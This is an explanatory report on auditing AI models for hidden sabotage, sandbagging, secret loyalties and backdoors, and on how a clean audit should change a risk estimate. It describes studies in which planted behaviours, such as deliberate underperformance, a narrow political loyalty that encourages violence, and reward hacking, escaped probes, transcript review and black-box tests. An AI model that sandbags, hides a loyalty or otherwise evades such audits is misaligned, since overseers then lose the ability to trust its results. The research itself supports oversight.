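The audit began with Petri, which produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from about 700 starting instructions. One human researcher then had two hours to review the results. He identified all five models correctly and put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs. He found clear examples even for models that committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of tests on ordinary users' coding tasks, so the search did far better than random sampling would have.

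The automated part of the audit was much weaker. On its own, Petri exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the bad transcripts of the other two, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into a summary and average scores. The researcher succeeded because he read the highest-scoring transcripts himself. If the manager had received only the automated report, he could have justified lowering his estimate from 10% to no less than 6.9%, because Petri alone exposed only one saboteur in three.

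This exercise measured both sensitivity and specificity, and the human auditor had no misses and no false alarms. With so few models, this is weak evidence of his accuracy, because an auditor who catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three one time in 20.

His verdicts on the benign models are also hard to treat as clean results. He gave each of them a probability of sabotage below 50%, and he saw some warning signs, including a false report that one model wrote while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues explain that a real audit would have followed up on these signs. The exercise shows that he could separate the two groups, but not that he could have told a hospital manager that one of the benign models was very probably safe, which is what the manager wants from a clean report.

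The benign models looked unusually suspicious, partly because all five misbehaved more in general than the Claude models that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues point out that with better-behaved benign models, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur. The benign models' misbehaviour therefore made the game harder and the result more impressive. An organiser could easily make an auditor look good by comparing roughly trained saboteurs with a polished commercial model, since the auditor might be detecting only the rough training.

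Treutlein and colleagues write that the result suggests their audit "would detect if current Claude models were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic". A clean result from the same audit is therefore evidence against overt sabotage. The exercise did not test for a saboteur that conceals its aim, makes errors that look like honest mistakes, or behaves well when it recognises a test. Jordan and Joseph's *Auditing games for sandbagging* reports a much worse result from a similar game with five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The blind team at first classified only one of the five correctly.

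### Newer trials with clean controls

Several papers from the second half of 2026 report results on both altered and clean models, though few were designed to measure negative assurance. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) come close to measuring it in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They asked 14 of the easier AuditBench models questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read a random selection of the answers, without a list of possible behaviours, and either described a hidden behaviour or concluded that there was none. It did the same for unaltered Llama models.

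The result depended heavily on the instructions the model received before the questions. One version forbade it to deny having a goal. Given 20 answers produced under that instruction, the auditor identified at least the topic of the planted behaviour in 80% of trials. But given 50 such answers from the untouched model, it correctly reported no hidden behaviour in only 8% of trials. In most of the others, the model had followed the instruction by inventing a goal, usually related to keeping users engaged, and the auditor had accepted it as real.

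With a specificity of 8%, a clean verdict is evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour only if models with one receive that verdict less than 8% of the time. The 80% identification rate doesn't show whether they do, because the remaining 20% includes wrong guesses as well as clean verdicts. With milder instructions, the untouched model received a clean verdict in about half of the trials. But when the auditor had only three answers to read, it identified the planted behaviour in about a quarter of trials or fewer under those instructions, compared with 38% under the stricter ones. Pressing a model harder to confess produced more true confessions and more false ones.

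The false confessions matter less to a manager who is worried about one specific behaviour. If a model falsely confesses to a goal about user engagement, that gives him no reason to suspect it of loyalty to Russia. If the auditor identifies the feared behaviour's topic 80% of the time when the behaviour is present, a report that doesn't mention that topic could lower his estimate of the chance that the model has the behaviour from 10% to 2.2% at best.

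Prasanna and colleagues mainly propose training a second model, the student, on the suspect model's answers to everyday requests. They hope the student will pick up the hidden behaviour faster than the habit of concealing it. When told not to deny having a goal, the original models confessed in 22% of answers on average, and their students confessed in 65% at their peak during training. Given three of the students' answers, the auditor identified the topic in 78% of trials.

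They also ran the whole procedure on a sound model, to check that it didn't create confessions. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the sound model's student confessed in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, the highest rate was 16.5%, against 97% and 100% for students of models that had those behaviours. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish a specified behaviour from its absence. But the gains were much smaller when the original model had been through the harsher concealment training. The blind auditor's students also came from the training stage at which they confessed most, which a real auditor couldn't identify without knowing the answer.

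*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) has many more controls. It tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by checking whether a model's results on individual questions make sense given its overall score. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones looks suspicious. The threshold for flagging a model gives a 10% false-alarm rate on 171 genuine models, so readers can calculate how strong a clean result would be as evidence against sandbagging.

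| Kind of sandbagging | Runs flagged | Clean-result likelihood ratio | Probability after a clean result, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 29 of 30 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| Targeted | 28 of 31 | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 | 0.72 | 7.4% |

A clean result is strong evidence against the first two kinds but weak evidence against the third, probably because a model that underperforms evenly produces the same pattern of results as one that is actually less able. The false-alarm rate is exactly 10% only for the models used to set the threshold, and it could differ for a new family of models.

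*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to detect password-triggered behaviour from the changes that further training makes to a model's weights, the numbers inside it. The method flagged every altered model in the study. It raised no false alarms at first, but all the clean models in that check came from one training recipe. When the clean models included some trained more slowly, it wrongly flagged two out of six. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms without losing any detections. However, for one of the three families of models, the threshold for flagging a model is still based on a single clean model.

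A detector like this can work very well on the fault it was built to find but fail on a closely related one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran an existing trigger scanner on 18 models whose training data had been poisoned so that they gave biased content on whole categories of task, without a trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, and their typical suspicion score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. On a separate model that did have a trigger, the scanner ranked the correct trigger first. However, the text it extracted from each of the 18 poisoned models contained fragments of the biased content, so an auditor who read that text might have caught some of them.

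## Where has a clean result told auditors little or nothing?

An auditor learns nothing from a clean result if bad models are as likely to get one as sound models. Two studies came close to this. In one, the auditors suspected nearly every model, including the sound ones. In the other, the fixed tests found nothing in any model until the auditor knew part of the secret.

### Five models and one clean verdict

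Developers choose a model's safeguards partly by testing what it can do, so a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on those tests may be released with too few safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) summarises a game that tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

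The organisers gave a blue team five models, two of which sandbagged. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and inspect their internals. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models, hoping that a sandbagger's scores would jump. The organisers didn't tell the team its results between the phases. The team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging.

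| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on several kinds of task | 25% (cleared) | 96% (flagged) |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises only | 93% (flagged) | 49% (cleared) |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% (flagged) | 92% (flagged) |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% (flagged) | 49% (cleared) |
| Yew | Benign, but looked larger than it was | 95% (flagged) | 95% (flagged) |

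Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Auditing games for sandbagging*, the full account of the game, that the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the rules for winning. The table therefore counts any probability above 50% as a flag. By that measure, the team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase it cleared only Cedar, writing that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was underperforming by at least ten percentage points on three of its five tests.

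Before the main game, the team practised on five simpler models, again including two sandbaggers. It put the probability of sandbagging at 15%, 15% and 30% for the three benign models, which were unaltered, and at 91% and 49% for the two sandbaggers. The next table shows how a clean verdict in each round would change a 10% prior that a model was sandbagging.

| Round | Sandbaggers cleared | Benign models cleared | Clean-result likelihood ratio | Probability after a clean verdict, from 10% |
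|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Main game, first phase | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | Infinite | 100% |
| Main game, second phase | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1.5 | 14.3% |

The team cleared one of the two sandbaggers every time. Its clean verdicts in the main game were misleading because it had stopped clearing benign models. Sensitivity usually matters more than specificity for interpreting a clean report, but only while the auditor clears most benign models.

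Nobody should use these ratios as estimates, because each comes from five models and one team. They do make it unlikely that the team was good at auditing models like these. An auditor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would clear at least one of two sandbaggers and flag all three benign models about one time in 5,000. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do so about one time in 11. (Both figures assume independent mistakes, whereas the same wrong expectation could have misled the team about several models.)

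The team did slightly better on individual tasks. It judged 21 combinations of model and task, and Cedar or Oak underperformed by at least ten points in four of them. Excluding one borderline case, the other 16 involved no serious sandbagging. In the first phase, the team missed three of the four and cleared nine of the 16, a ratio of 1.33. In the second, it missed one and cleared eight, a ratio of 0.5. At that ratio, a clean verdict on a single task would have lowered a 10% prior to 5.3%. But all three of the second phase's correct flags were for Cedar, so this is mostly evidence about one model.

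### How harmless habits caused false alarms

Baobab had the odd habits of overusing double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. Neither habit affected its scores, but both set off the team's deception probes. The team could see that the habits were responsible but could not subtract their effect to check what was left.

An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts also reported strong evidence of sandbagging. It pointed to impossible arithmetic and to a score of 49.9% on a difficult science test, which it thought suspiciously close to half. Arithmetic errors are weak evidence of sandbagging, because models make them even when trying their best.

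Maple's probe scores looked high because the team compared each model's scores with its scores on a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the team later used a larger and more varied set.

The organisers had given the team a small model that it could trust to be benign. Yew was a copy of that model with added layers that did nothing, but the team gave it a 95% probability of sandbagging. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable, so it became suspicious when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed.

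Odd habits like these can arise without anyone planting them, and they raise the suspicion scores of benign models until they overlap with those of bad ones. In the practice round, the benign model with the highest suspicion score was an unaltered one that kept leaving out a closing bracket. An automated search for signs of deliberate failure returned 73 hits on it, more than on any other model.

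### Ten methods

Taylor and colleagues report on ten ways of detecting sandbagging. They tried the last three in the table only after they knew which models were sandbagging, so those results are weaker evidence of what a blind team could have done.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar, and raised false alarms on benign models |
| Prompting for better scores | Some benign models improved more than Cedar |
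| Having the model write the user's side | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than benign models |
| Deception probes | Pointed correctly to Cedar, but failed on Oak |
| Training on one worked example of the task | Restored both sandbaggers' scores, but also raised some benign models' scores |
| Training on a different task | Raised Cedar's scores, but not Oak's on hacking |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Raised no model's scores |
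| Probes trained on sandbagging | Pointed to Cedar on some tasks, but missed Oak |
| Adding noise to the model's weights | Gains on sandbagged tasks overlapped with gains on other tasks |
| Sparse autoencoders | Showed suspicious features in the sandbaggers, but also one in an unaltered model |

Training models not to refuse requests produced no improvement in any of them, so an auditor who tried it and saw no improvement would have learned nothing about whether the model was hiding something.

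Such a test led the team to withdraw a correct accusation against Oak, which it had flagged in the first phase. In the second phase, the team trained Oak on two other kinds of task, saw no improvement on the hacking exercises, and lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. But Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and the researchers later found that training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking performance. A clean result was therefore to be expected even if Oak was sandbagging.

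When the researchers later trained Oak on a single worked hacking exercise, its score rose by 35 percentage points. The team had run out of time to try this, and it hadn't trained Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew if it had run these experiments. It would then have classified four of the five correctly, and both of its clean verdicts would have been right. This is a judgement in hindsight, but it suggests the clean verdicts were poor partly because the team hadn't finished its tests.

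### A loyalty that the tests didn't find

Suppose the hospital manager worries that the model secretly favours one drug company, but the auditor doesn't know which company or which patients' letters would trigger the bias. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a more extreme version of this problem. Their three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), were secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user showed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

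The behaviour appeared in about 70% of 200 conversations with each model when the user met its condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% when the user supported a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their text output. They used five fixed techniques: asking about loyalties directly, starting the model's answer for it, starting a supposedly private scratchpad, having the model continue raw text, and having it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The totals below combine the three model sizes.

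| What the auditor knew | Detections in 450 responses from loyal models | Detections in 450 responses from unaltered models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 |
| The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0 | 0 |
| The politician, but not the condition | 21 (4.7%) | 0 |
| Both | 52 (11.6%) | 0 |

Until the auditor knew which politician the model was loyal to (the "principal", in the study's terms), the loyal and unaltered models gave the same clean result. The likelihood ratio was therefore about one, and a clean report should have left a 10% prior probability of hidden loyalty at 10%. Four further versions of the loyal model also escaped detection at these levels. If we treat all seven loyal models as independent, an auditor who catches 35% of such models would still miss all seven about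 one time in 20. The true ratio could therefore be as low as 0.65, in which case a clean report would lower the 10% to 6.7%. But all seven had the same loyalty and came from the same family, so even this limit is uncertain.

The fixed techniques mostly pressed the model to talk about its loyalty and rarely put it in a conversation where the loyalty would show. The behaviour wasn't rare once activated, since it then appeared 70% of the time. If even one in ten of the auditor's conversations had met the condition, each conversation would have had about a 7% chance of exposing the behaviour, and 30 independent conversations would have had an 89% chance of exposing it at least once.

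The perfect record on unaltered models should also be treated with some caution. Models under this kind of pressure often invent secrets, so a response counted as a detection only if it matched the actual loyalty. An AI judge first picked out the suspicious responses, and Lamerton and Roger then rejected about a third of them by hand, which they could do because they knew the actual loyalty. An auditor who knows only that hidden objectives exist can't check a confession this way, so she might raise false alarms that the study's scoring removed.

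### Detection per response and detection per audit

Once the auditor knew the politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% of responses from the smallest model and 10% from the largest. It would be a mistake to conclude that an audit has a sensitivity of 10%. The auditor reads all 30 responses, and one convincing response is enough for her to flag the model. If the responses were independent, her chance of seeing at least one would be:

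1 − (1 − 0.10)^30 ≈ 96%

The responses weren't independent, because Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts for each technique and sampled three responses to each. A prompt that works or fails once will probably do the same again. Responses to different prompts may be related too, since a model that deflects one direct question about its loyalty may deflect them all. The table shows how much this dependence matters if the rate is 10% per response and the auditor never raises a false alarm.

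| How the 30 responses are related | Chance that the audit detects the loyalty | Probability of the loyalty after a clean audit, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 96% | 0.5% |
| The three responses to each prompt always agree | 65% | 3.7% |
| All 30 always agree | 10% | 9.1% |

The manager therefore can't use a rate per response to work out how far to lower his estimate. He needs to know what share of bad models the auditor catches with the whole audit, and researchers can measure that share only by repeating the audit on many models.

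Each audit covered 150 responses per model across all five techniques. When the auditor knew the politician, it detected six of the seven loyal models at least once and raised no false alarms on the three unaltered ones. Taken at face value, these results give a clean audit a likelihood ratio of 0.14, which would lower a 10% prior to 1.6%. A single clean response, at the 4.7% detection rate for single responses, would lower it only to 9.6%. But two of the six detected models were caught by just one response in 150. If that is their true rate and responses are independent, a repeat audit would have only a 63% chance of detecting each one.

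Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated auditor, for 20 conversations with each model at each level. Its scores largely failed to separate loyal models from unaltered ones until it was given both the politician and the condition. Even then, the smallest unaltered model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, while its loyal counterpart did so in 40%. The loyal model was therefore twice as likely to produce a clean conversation (60% against 30%), and seeing one would raise a 10% prior probability of loyalty to 18%. These rates are rough because each comes from only 20 conversations, but they show why an auditor who sees something alarming should try the same conversation on a comparable model without the loyalty.

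### Would better access help?

Both studies suggest that access to more than a model's text would help. In the sandbagging game, text-based methods largely failed, and the AI Security Institute notes that the promising methods, such as probes and training on worked examples, need deeper access than outside testers often get. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, finetuning a small share of each model's parameters separated altered models from controls, but ten prompt-based attacks did not.

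Access to a model's internals doesn't help much if the auditor can't interpret what she finds. The blue team had this access for every model from the start, and its deception probes clearly flagged Cedar. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and called Cedar the one safe model.

An auditor with access to the training data might have found the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger drew random samples of 100 training conversations from three datasets, each with a different share of conversations that taught the loyalty, and asked an AI monitor to rate how concerning they were.

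| Share of the data that taught the loyalty | Conversations given the highest rating | Of these, conversations that taught the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. But in each sample the monitor also gave its highest rating to two ordinary conversations, so it would probably flag some in a harmless data set too. Somebody has to read the flagged conversations before they count as evidence. A clean sample is also less reassuring when harmful conversations are rarer. If they make up 3.125% of the data, a sample of 100 has about a 4% chance of containing none, but at 0.1% the chance would be 90%.

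The manager could supply some of the missing knowledge by naming the drug companies that worry him. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible principal with each plausible condition and comparing the results, but warn that this soon becomes impractical. With 50 companies, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the auditor would need 20,000 conversations.

These studies don't show that text-based audits are always worthless. Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate detection rates from ten models and a single team. All four of their sandbaggers started from the same original model, and the red team chose its models and tasks to defeat the auditors. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch, because it may have to reason about when to sandbag, or harder, because it could adapt to the tests.

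The loyalty study tested one artificial loyalty in models that are small by current standards. That loyalty was unusually narrow, since it showed up less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, even when Petri was told exactly what to look for. Concern about hidden loyalties doesn't depend entirely on artificial examples, though. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a released model that consulted one individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Somebody noticed that case, so it doesn't show how often audits would miss others like it.

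## When can an auditor's stated probability be trusted?

Suppose the auditor gives a 2% chance that the hospital manager's model has a hidden behaviour. If she is calibrated, about one in fifty of the models she rates at 2% has one, and the manager can use her figure as it stands. He can't tell from one report whether she is calibrated, because a model rated at 2% may or may not have a hidden behaviour. Somebody has to check her probabilities for many models against whether each one had a hidden behaviour.

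### Testing calibration

In a calibration test, the organisers give the auditor a mixture of altered and clean models and ask for the probability that each one has been altered. They then group the models by the probability the auditor gave and count how many in each group were altered. The result is a reliability table, such as this one for an invented trial with 100 altered models and 100 clean ones.

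| Stated probability | Bad models | Clean models | Share that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| 30% | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 70% | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| 98% | 46 | 4 | 92% |

This auditor is overconfident at both ends. One in ten of the models she rated 2% was bad, so anyone who relied on that figure in this trial would have underestimated the risk fivefold. Yet her average stated probability is 46.6%, close to the true 50%. *Perioperative risk scores*, a medical review, calls the comparison of averages "calibration-in-the-large". It checks the spread of the predictions separately with a calibration slope, which is below 1 when the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low. Someone with a clean report needs the slope, and above all the row for the auditor's lowest probabilities.

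Real auditors can do worse than this. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to assume a 50% chance of sabotage, and when an auditor stated a probability below 30%, a reader would have been justified in estimating about 40%.

Researchers often condense such a table into a single score. *CUAAudit* (2026), which tests AI auditors that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer, uses the Brier score. For hidden behaviour, let p be the auditor's stated probability for a model, and let y be 1 if the model is bad and 0 if it is clean. Then:

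Brier score = average of (p − y)² over all models

Lower is better, and an auditor who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The score is strictly proper, which means that she gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. If she thinks the chance is q but reports p, her expected score on that model is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, so she loses by exaggerating in either direction. The rules of the sandbagging game instead gave its blue team an incentive to exaggerate.

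The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well an auditor separates bad models from good ones, so *CUAAudit* is only partly right to treat a lower score as better calibration. In the invented trial, half the models are bad, so an auditor who said 50% for every model would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.25. The overconfident auditor gets a better score, 0.153, because she separates the two groups fairly well. Organisers should therefore publish the table as well as the score.

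The logarithmic score, or log-loss, is also proper. It is the average of −ln(the probability the auditor gave to what turned out to be true), and always saying 50% scores 0.693. It suits negative assurance better than the Brier score does because it is more sensitive to mistakes about small probabilities. Suppose the true risk for a group of models is 1%, but the auditor says 0.1%. Her mistake worsens her expected Brier score by less than 1% and her expected logarithmic score by 25%. A manager who wants the risk down to 0.1% needs to know about this mistake.

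### A perfect ranking that reassures nobody

Suppose an auditor reports a 90% risk that a model is bad for every bad model, and a 60% risk for every clean one. She ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and never gives false reassurance, since she never puts the risk below 60%. But the manager can't use her report to accept a model. His estimate started at 10%, and taking even her lowest figure literally would raise it to 60%.

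If 10% of models are bad, the auditor's Brier score is 0.325. Someone who gave every model a 10% probability of being bad, without looking at any, would get a better (lower) score of 0.09.

Her reports still contain the information the manager wants. Once the organisers have seen that the models she rates 60% are clean and those she rates 90% are bad, they can tell him to read 60% as close to zero and 90% as close to 100%. This is recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency the organisers observed. It leaves AUROC unchanged.

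The size of the trial limits how close to zero the manager can put the probability that the model is bad. If the trial included 100 bad models and the auditor rated none of them 60%, then by the rule of three she might still give that rating to up to about 3% of bad models. If he cautiously assumes 3%, a rating of 60% lowers his probability from 10% to 0.3%. Without such a trial, he has no basis for treating her 60% as reassurance.

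### A detector that overstated its evidence

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a detector that ranks well but gives far too extreme probabilities. Amram instructed a chatbot to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully, then discarded any answers in which something looked wrong. The detector is a base model, a language model not yet trained to be an assistant. For each remaining answer, it calculates the probability that an assistant that secretly wants to do harm would give that answer, and the probability that an ordinary assistant would. Amram took the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities and summed it over 30 answers.

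These sums separated the secretly harmful chatbot from the ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. When Amram asked the chatbot which instructions had produced each answer, its replies scored only 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

An auditor should not put the sums straight into Bayes' rule, because they are not true log-likelihood ratios. When Amram treated them as if they were, the resulting probabilities had a logarithmic score of 2.12, about three times as bad as saying 50% every time. Amram also fitted a correction. Starting from even odds, it lowers an apparent 99.9% chance of secret harm to about 31% and raises an apparent 0.1% chance to about 3%, which is about thirty times the risk an auditor would report by taking the sum literally.

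Recalibration worked when it used answers whose origin the auditor knew. An auditor can produce such answers by instructing the audited model to adopt the secret, then instructing it again without the secret. Amram fitted the correction on answers to half the questions and tested it on the other half, where the score improved from 2.12 to 0.35. The best possible score for any correction of this kind was 0.30.

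Amram fitted a correction on a test that distinguished a chatbot told to love owls from one told to love eagles, then applied it to the test for secret harm. The score was 0.90, still worse than saying 50% every time. Corrections fitted on answers from a different family of models were also unreliable. Amram acknowledges that even the successful result is a best case, because the same chatbot kept the secret and supplied the data for the correction. A model that acquired its secret through training might not reproduce the behaviour when an auditor instructs it to.

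### Clean controls

If every model in a trial is bad, an auditor can get the best possible score by saying 100% each time without looking. Recalibrating an auditor's figures on such a trial would turn all of them into 100%. Without its clean models, the 2% row in the invented table above would show six models, all bad, and a reader would conclude that the auditor's most reassuring reports were worthless, when in fact 54 of the 60 models in that row were clean. AuditBench had no clean models, so it can't show whether an auditor's low probabilities can be trusted.

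The controls should also include models with harmless peculiarities. Amram tried the detector with a vaguer description, an assistant with some "hidden intention". In three of four comparisons, the owl-loving chatbot's answers then looked more like those of an assistant with a hidden intention than the secretly harmful chatbot's answers did. Organisers who used only ordinary controls would not have discovered this.

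### What the auditor is told

A trial can include clean models and still give the wrong false-alarm rate if the instructions reveal what to expect. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured this effect in a related task, which concerned faults in records rather than hidden behaviour in a model. Six AI agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, and each filed a report. A language model then read the reports and had to say whether a defect had entered and, if so, at which step.

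When a neutral prompt told the auditor that there might be no defect and that reporting none could be correct, it made no accusations in 7,996 clean episodes in which every agent had stayed silent. When an earlier version of the prompt falsely stated that somebody had introduced a defect, the auditor claimed to see one in 62.3% of the silent clean episodes in one set and 83.3% in another. Arslan treats these two figures as measuring compliance with a false statement and draws no conclusions from them about how auditors behave without such a statement.

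These results are still a warning to anyone who organises an auditing game. An auditor who is told that every model has a defect may report one that isn't there, so her false-alarm rate in that game would be weak evidence of how she treats the manager's model. Arslan's auditor located real defects at least as often under the neutral prompt as under the prompt that asserted a defect. In one of the two sets, the rates were 38.2% and 26.0% respectively, and in the other the prompt made no difference.

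Arslan generated the 7,996 silent episodes from 480 underlying cases, so the auditor's perfect record on them doesn't come from 7,996 independent tests. When one of the agents had raised a false alarm, the same model with the same neutral prompt accused an innocent party in 34.4% of clean episodes in one set and 62.6% in the other. Its specificity therefore fell from 100% to as low as 37%.

Arslan traced much of this influence to one clause in each report, where the agent named the step it suspected. In the first set, when no agent had suspected the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. Deleting the clause raised that figure to 45.2%. When an agent had been right, deleting the clause lowered the auditor's success rate from 70.5% to 55.7%. If organisers plan to show an AI auditor an earlier team's conclusions, they should also show it such conclusions in the calibration trial,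 including some that are wrong.

### What the auditor is given

Background material can change the outcome of an audit even when it contains no verdict. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for three behaviours in AI coding agents, including reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. A panel of AI judges scored each run from 1 to 10, with about 20 runs for each combination of auditor, audited model and material.

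| Average reward-hacking score | No extra material | With a real codebase | With transcripts from a related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |

The audited model was the same in every cell of this table. A reader who saw only the 1.3 might conclude that the model hardly ever cheats, while one who saw only the 9.1 would conclude that it cheats almost whenever it can.

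The transcripts showed how the audited model had behaved on a test of reward hacking, but Slater and colleagues got most of the increase by supplying only the abstract of the paper that described the test. The auditor therefore seems to have learned how to provoke cheating in general, rather than where this particular model was weak. When the researchers used another group's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, although a library of codebases still lowered them for three of the four pairs of models. Neither had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

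It isn't clear which of the scores is closest to the truth. Slater and colleagues suggest two explanations and don't decide between them. The codebase may have restricted the auditor to scenarios unlikely to provoke the behaviour, in which case 1.3 is false reassurance. Or the model may cheat less when a task looks realistic, in which case 1.3 could be the better guide to ordinary use. In either case, a reliability table compiled for an auditor without a codebase shouldn't be applied to the same auditor with one.

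### How many models a trial needs

Suppose an auditor flags all three bad models in a trial and neither of the two clean ones, as happened in the overt-saboteur exercise that Treutlein and colleagues ran. The 5% convention behind the rule of three gives a lower limit on her sensitivity, s, from the three bad models, and on her specificity, c, from the two clean ones:

s³ = 0.05, so s ≈ 37%

c² = 0.05, so c ≈ 22%

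If both rates really were that low, her likelihood ratio for a clean result would be 0.63/0.22, or 2.8, and a clean report would be evidence that the model was bad. That is too pessimistic, because she would then have had only a one in 400 chance of getting all five right. But an auditor who flagged each model at random with 60% probability would get all five right 3.5% of the time. The trial is therefore decent evidence that she does better than guessing, but very weak evidence about how much better.

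Longer perfect records support stronger claims. The last column of this table assumes that she never raises a false alarm.

| Bad models flagged without a miss | Lower limit on sensitivity | Probability after a clean result, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.8% |
| 30 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.1% |

To support a claim of 99% sensitivity, an auditor needs to test 299 bad models and detect them all. If she misses one, she needs to test about 473 in total.

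The manager could act on his best estimate instead of a cautious limit. One way to get an estimate is to treat every sensitivity and specificity from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the trial. Three detections in three then give an expected sensitivity of 4/5, and two correct clean results in two give an expected specificity of 3/4. With these values, a clean report would lower his probability from 10% to 2.9%, less than half of the 6.6% in the table. This is a reasonable basis for a bet, but most of the reassurance comes from the starting assumption, because five models provide little evidence.

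Checking stated probabilities takes even more models than checking verdicts. If the auditor gives 100 models a 1% risk and all of them turn out to be clean, the rule of three rules out only risks above about 3%, three times what she stated. To show in the same way that her 0.1% means no more than 0.1%, the organisers would need about 3,000 models with that rating, all of them clean.

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a general version of this for AI systems that state their confidence in their answers. If a system is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, any method needs at least roughly 1/ε cases with known correct answers to detect a calibration error of about that size. For a test with 14,042 questions, Wang calculates that the unavoidable error in measuring a typical system's calibration is about 4.7 times the error in measuring its accuracy.

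Wang also proves that, in the worst case, a second AI can't tell whether an auditor is well calibrated by checking whether its probabilities look reasonable. A calibrated auditor and a badly calibrated one could give identical answers with identical confidence, and telling them apart would require knowing the correct answers. A second AI might still notice an obvious blunder, but however capable it is, its approval can't replace a trial in which the organisers know which models are bad.

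### When the base rate changes

Half of the models in the invented trial were bad, so its reliability table is correct only for populations with that proportion of bad models. The manager thinks about one in ten models like his is bad. Suppose the auditor still gives a 2% probability of being bad to 6% of bad models and 54% of clean ones, as she did in the trial. The table below shows how many of the models she rates at 2% would actually be bad in populations of 1,000 models.

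| Share of models that are bad | Bad models rated 2% | Clean models rated 2% | How to read her 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 535 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 6 | 486 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| 90% | 54 | 54 | 50% |

Her stated 2% is too low for the trial and slightly too high for the manager. If he used the organisers' recalibrated figure of 10%, he would leave his estimate unchanged, when her clean report should have lowered it to 1.2%. A manager who started at 90% would make the opposite mistake, accepting 10% when the right figure was 50%.

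*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the correction. The likelihood of the evidence, given that a condition is present or absent, doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so only the prior has to be replaced:

new odds = recalibrated odds × (new prior odds / prior odds in the trial)

For the manager this is 1/9 × (1/9)/1, or 1/81, which gives 1.2% as before.

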